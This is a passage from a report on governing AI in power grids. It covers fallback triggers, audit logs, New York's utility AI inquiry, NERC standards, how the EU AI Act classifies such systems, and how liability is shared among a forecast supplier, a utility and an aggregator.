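Limits reduce the damage from a bad decision, but the grid still needs a person or another system to take over, and something has to trigger that switch. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) borrow an idea from vehicle safety standards. Designers define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, then build it to detect when it has left them and switch to a safe mode. For a load forecast, the trigger could be a temperature outside the training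 data, missing inputs, or a gap of more than 3 GW between forecast and measured load that lasts half an hour.

If a trigger is too sensitive, operators will get used to dismissing it, but if it is too lax, it will act after the damage is done. A utility can replay past storms to see how often and how early each trigger would have acted. It should not rely on the system's own confidence, because a model can report high confidence in a wrong forecast when the weather is unlike its training data. The utility should also treat the system going silent as a trigger, which would have helped FirstEnergy.

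The rule that takes over should be simple enough for staff to predict. A forecaster can fall back on a temperature regression with a wide margin, and a battery can stop trading and respond only to frequency. The simple rule will usually cost more to run. It also needs testing against the kinds of emergency likely to trigger it. Spain's load shedding, for example, was simple and automatic but did not suit high voltage.

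Staff have to practise with the fallback while the main system still works. They can run a shift each month with the forecasting tool switched off, or have operators rotate simulated outages by hand. A forecast made by hand will probably be worse that day, so the utility can hold extra reserves during the exercise or run it in a simulator. However, a simulator won't reveal a missing password or an out-of-date telephone list.

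Finally, the fallback must not depend on whatever failed. FirstEnergy's second server took over the stalled program from the first, so it gave no protection. To check for shared parts, engineers can list everything each system needs, including power, network, data, software and staff, then remove each item in a test. A control room that relies on one mobile network to call in extra dispatchers may be unable to reach them if the same blackout cuts the network's power.

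People should also decide in advance who may switch the main system back on. If the software resumes as soon as the condition that triggered the fallback clears, the two could alternate every few minutes and make load swing. A minimum time in fallback mode prevents that. A person should then confirm with the control room that the original fault is gone. FirstEnergy's computer staff did not do this when they restarted the servers.

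## Auditing the system and assigning responsibility

After a blackout, investigators have to find out what the software did. Frequency recorders show when the grid began to fail, and plant logs show which units disconnected, but neither shows why a model forecast 127 GW of demand or why an aggregator stopped limiting its customers' air conditioners at 7 p.m. Investigators need records made at the time, because the utility may have retrained the model by the following week.

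### What an investigator needs

| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Version of the model and software, with settings | Did the error follow an update? |
| Inputs as the model received them, with source and time | Was the weather or meter data wrong, late or missing? |
| Forecast and uncertainty range | Did the range include what happened? |
| Limits in force on the software's authority | Did it stay within them? |
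| Each command, and the account that sent it | Did a person, a program or an intruder act? |
| What the operator saw, and any edit or override | Did human review help or hurt? |
| Response of the devices, and measured load | Did the devices obey, and did load rebound? |

The utility has to save the inputs exactly as they arrived, because weather providers and meter companies later correct their data. A rerun with corrected data could produce a good forecast and hide the cause of the bad one. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) attributes the difficulty of reproducing AI behaviour to nondeterministic models and to their data, configurations and policies, so recording a version number isn't enough. A neural network forecaster usually gives nearly the same answer to the same inputs, but a language-model agent may not, so the agent's log has to include everything it read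 and every action it took.

Logs also need accurate clocks to show the order of events. In the Iberian blackout, generators in Badajoz disconnected one second before a larger group elsewhere, so a log that was two seconds off could put the effect before the cause. The task force on the 2003 blackout pieced its timeline together from thousands of records and recommended wider use of synchronised recorders. NERC's standards now require fault recorders at important substations to keep time to within two milliseconds, but the rule does not cover forecasting software.

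Few utilities seem to keep records like these. In October 2026 an expert told Wilden that most utilities could not work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, and nobody has published a count.

Storage is a small part of the cost of keeping audit records. If an aggregator logs a command and a reply for each of 50,000 devices every five minutes, at 200 bytes per record, the logs take up 5.8 GB a day, or about 2.1 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The staff time needed to keep the records complete and usable costs more. A utility can test the records by picking a past day at random and asking someone who was not on shift to use them to reproduce that day's forecast and commands. If the rerun differs from the original by 300 MW, something is missing from the record.

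### New York's inquiry

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how gas, water and electric utilities use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities must file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose the policies and procedures that govern them. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), they must report twice a year and specify the kind of model, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due within 60 days, by mid-November.

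The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. The same wording appears in US federal law. The definition is broad enough to include a simple regression forecast and perhaps a conventional dispatch program. That breadth is useful because a badly chosen objective does as much harm in a regression as in a neural network. But it leaves utilities to decide how much of their older software to list.

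Utility Dive reports that the commission's list of risks includes hallucinations, bias, lack of transparency, privacy, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The list omits two of the main risks to a grid, which are many controllers acting together and software that effectively pursues the wrong objective. The commission plans to judge utilities' procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks", but it doesn't appear to have decided which frameworks to use or what to require of a utility that falls short. An inventory can also show only that a utility uses a forecasting model, so a log is still needed to show what the model did on a particular night.

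Inventories tend to have gaps. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) describes a 2025 audit by the state comptroller, which found that state agencies lacked the guidance and training to identify their own AI systems. It predicted that the state's inventory would miss some uses. Staff may also use tools that nobody approved or documented, which Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call "shadow AI" in *SoK* (2026). For example, if an engineer asks a public chatbot to explain an alarm, the utility has no record of it.

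Connecticut may go further. On 13 October, its attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator for a similar review. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe* (2026) reports that they want the review to cover load forecasting and outside suppliers, and to require utilities to report each system's objective and how much human oversight it has. The regulator could then ask whether each objective accounts for blackouts.

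### What binds grid operators in North America

Stewart and colleagues found no widespread regulation of AI in the electricity sector, but NERC's reliability standards still require operators to keep the grid reliable whatever tools they use. These standards are mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them. One of them, TOP-001, requires operators to act to maintain reliability in their area. A faulty forecast doesn't remove that duty, which is consistent with NERC's view that a person should have the final say.

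Other standards cover parts of what an investigator would want.

| Standard | What it requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| TOP-002 | A plan for the next day that covers expected demand, and a method for five-day hourly forecasts in extreme cold | Any limit on forecast error |
| TOP-010 | A monitor that alerts staff if their alarm software fails, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003 | A similar check on forecasting tools |
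| CIP-007 | Security logs, such as logins, kept for 90 days at major control centres | A model's inputs and outputs |
| CIP-010 | A record of installed software versions, and approval of changes | An explicit rule for retrained models |
| CIP-013 | A plan for supplier risks, including disclosure of known security flaws | Whether the supplier keeps to its contract |
| EOP-004 | A report, usually within 24 hours, on events such as emergency load shedding of 100 MW or more | Forecast errors that reserves absorb |

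The three CIP standards concern cybersecurity and centre on equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A tool that produces only a day-ahead forecast could therefore fall outside them, unless it shares a protected network with equipment they cover. The 15-minute test suits a hijacked switch better than a poor day-ahead forecast, which can determine whether a power station has fuel the next morning.

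### Whether a load forecast is a "safety component" in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly.

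A pure load forecast is probably not a safety component. The Act's recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The European Commission gives a fire alarm in a data centre as one example. A load forecast protects people only indirectly, and operators need one to schedule power plants.

However, the definition in the 2024 text also includes a component whose failure endangers health or safety, and a forecast that is 9 GW too low on a freezing morning could do that. But classification depends on the intended use. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the test in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) as a narrow gateway with several conditions, all of which a system must meet.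 The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

A learned program that decides when to shed load would be much more likely to qualify as high-risk, since its purpose is to prevent a collapse. A utility could also create a high-risk system by accident, for example by connecting a forecast that a supplier sold for planning to automatic load shedding. Under the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

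High-risk systems must log events automatically, and the companies that provide and use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Providers must also report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure suffers a serious and irreversible disruption. Six months may be too short for an investigation, since FERC opened its case against the Rumford mill eight months after the mill inflated its baseline. A utility would do better to keep records for several years, and those from major storms permanently, because it also needs them to test new models.

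### Voluntary guidance

In December 2025, nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries, led by the US agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) comes closer than the binding rules to specifying the records an investigator needs. It recommends logging timestamps, inputs and outputs, and giving each AI system an identity in the logs that is clearly distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. That advice addresses a common weakness. In a survey that was not specific to utilities, reported by Geller (2026) in *Companies are failing to keep up with AI’s sprawl*, three-quarters of organisations said they did not fully oversee the accounts of AI agents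 and other AI tools.

Under the guidance, operators should also negotiate contracts that disclose any AI features in a product and let the operator switch them off. Suppliers should tell customers about security flaws and about signs that a system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. For example, a supplier should disclose that a forecasting model double-counts holidays, even though this isn't a security flaw.

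All of this is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that AI decisions can be hard to trace and that existing technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing. Energy regulators have added little binding detail since then, though New York's inquiry may produce some. Hodgson Russ' *The New York Public Service Commission Takes Steps* describes the state's separate proceeding on utility cybersecurity, which includes draft regulations.

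### One forecast and three companies

Suppose a US utility that balances its own grid buys its load forecast from a supplier. Whenever the forecast peak exceeds 5,000 MW, the utility's software sends an aggregator a request to switch off 200 MW of electric heating for two hours around the peak. One January day, an update from the supplier shifts the weather data by two hours. The forecast puts the peak at 6 p.m. instead of 8 p.m., so the heaters go off at 5 p.m. and come back on together at 7 p.m. The rebound adds 150 MW to demand as the real peak approaches. Reserves run out, and the utility cuts off 120 MW of other customers' load for an hour.

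All three companies did well by the measures in their contracts. The supplier had promised an average error below 3 per cent over the year. If its error is normally 2 per cent and was 10 per cent that day, the annual average rises by only 0.02 percentage points. The utility's software followed its rule, and the aggregator delivered 200 MW for both hours and earned its full payment.

The utility has the clearest legal duties. It must report the load shedding because 120 MW is above the reporting threshold, though that rule would not have applied if it had cut off 80 MW. NERC can investigate whether the utility acted to maintain reliability. The state regulator can ask why the utility acted on a new version of the forecast without testing it, and may refuse to let it charge customers for the cost.

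The supplier's duties come mainly from its contract, because NERC's standards don't bind software companies. The supply-chain standard requires the utility to plan for security flaws, but it doesn't cover ordinary bugs such as a two-hour shift in weather data. At $10,000 per MWh, the outage cost customers $1.2 million. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to a year's fees. If this one does, and the fees are $200,000, the supplier would pay at most a sixth of the customers' loss.

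NERC's standards also do not apply to the aggregator, because they do not cover local distribution. Market rules penalize aggregators for claiming reductions that did not happen, but this reduction was real. The aggregator has breached its contract only if the contract limits how fast load may return.

Customers may have no claim after an outage, because utilities' terms of service commonly exclude liability unless the utility was grossly negligent. In 1985 New York's highest court held that Con Edison was not liable to a tenant who fell on dark stairs during the 1977 blackout, because the landlord held the contract for electricity in the building's common areas.

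EU law would go further in some respects. Its cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers aggregators above a certain size and requires them to give a first warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. But if the aggregator's platform worked as programmed, there may be no incident to report. New EU liability rules also treat software as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person could in principle sue the software's maker, but would have to trace the injury through the decisions of two other companies.

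Thapa and colleagues list unclear responsibility between supplier and operator as one reason a local AI failure can spread. The utility is best placed to take overall responsibility because it alone deals with both other companies. It should name one person who is accountable for the whole chain, from weather data to heaters. Its contracts can then require notice of every update, access to both companies' logs and a limit on how fast load returns.

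Small utilities may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, so a regulator or a group of utilities could write standard ones. The contract should also cover what happens if the supplier closes. Stewart and colleagues mention short-lived companies as a problem for utilities, and a bankrupt supplier's records may disappear with it. Having a third party keep a copy of the model and its logs would protect against that.

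### Sharing incidents and supplier faults

The best argument for sharing reports is that many utilities use the same software. Suppose 20 utilities receive a faulty update, and each has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the fault on any given day. A utility on its own would take ten days on average to find it, but there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will notice it on the first day. If the supplier then has to warn the others, they can all return to the old version before the next cold morning.

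A detailed fault report could show an attacker which data a utility trusts, reveal customers' habits or expose a supplier's methods. Companies also fear that a candid report will become evidence in a lawsuit. These concerns justify limiting who sees the details, but the supplier's other customers still need the affected version number and the symptoms within hours. A public summary can follow once the fault is fixed. Similarly, *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 103-E* requires a public inventory of state agencies' AI but lets the state withhold information that would endanger the security of its systems.

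Two existing programmes show how to encourage honest reporting. NERC publishes lessons from equipment and software failures without naming the company involved. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from US aviation since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Both kinds of programme can include near misses, such as a 10 GW forecast error on a day with ample reserves. These are well worth reporting because blackouts are too rare to learn from alone.

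Reporting requirements could also discourage utilities from adopting useful software. Advocates of AI tools say that years of rejection by regulators have already made utilities reluctant to pursue them (Colman, 2026, *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*). If a new forecast requires far more paperwork than an old one, a utility may keep the old one even though it is worse in a cold snap. It would be fairer to base the requirements on how much load a system can affect, whatever its method. A program to improve customers' energy reports would then need little more than an entry in the inventory. The threshold should count the combined load of all the utilities a supplier serves, because 20 utilities that each move 50 MW on the same faulty forecast will together move 1 GW.
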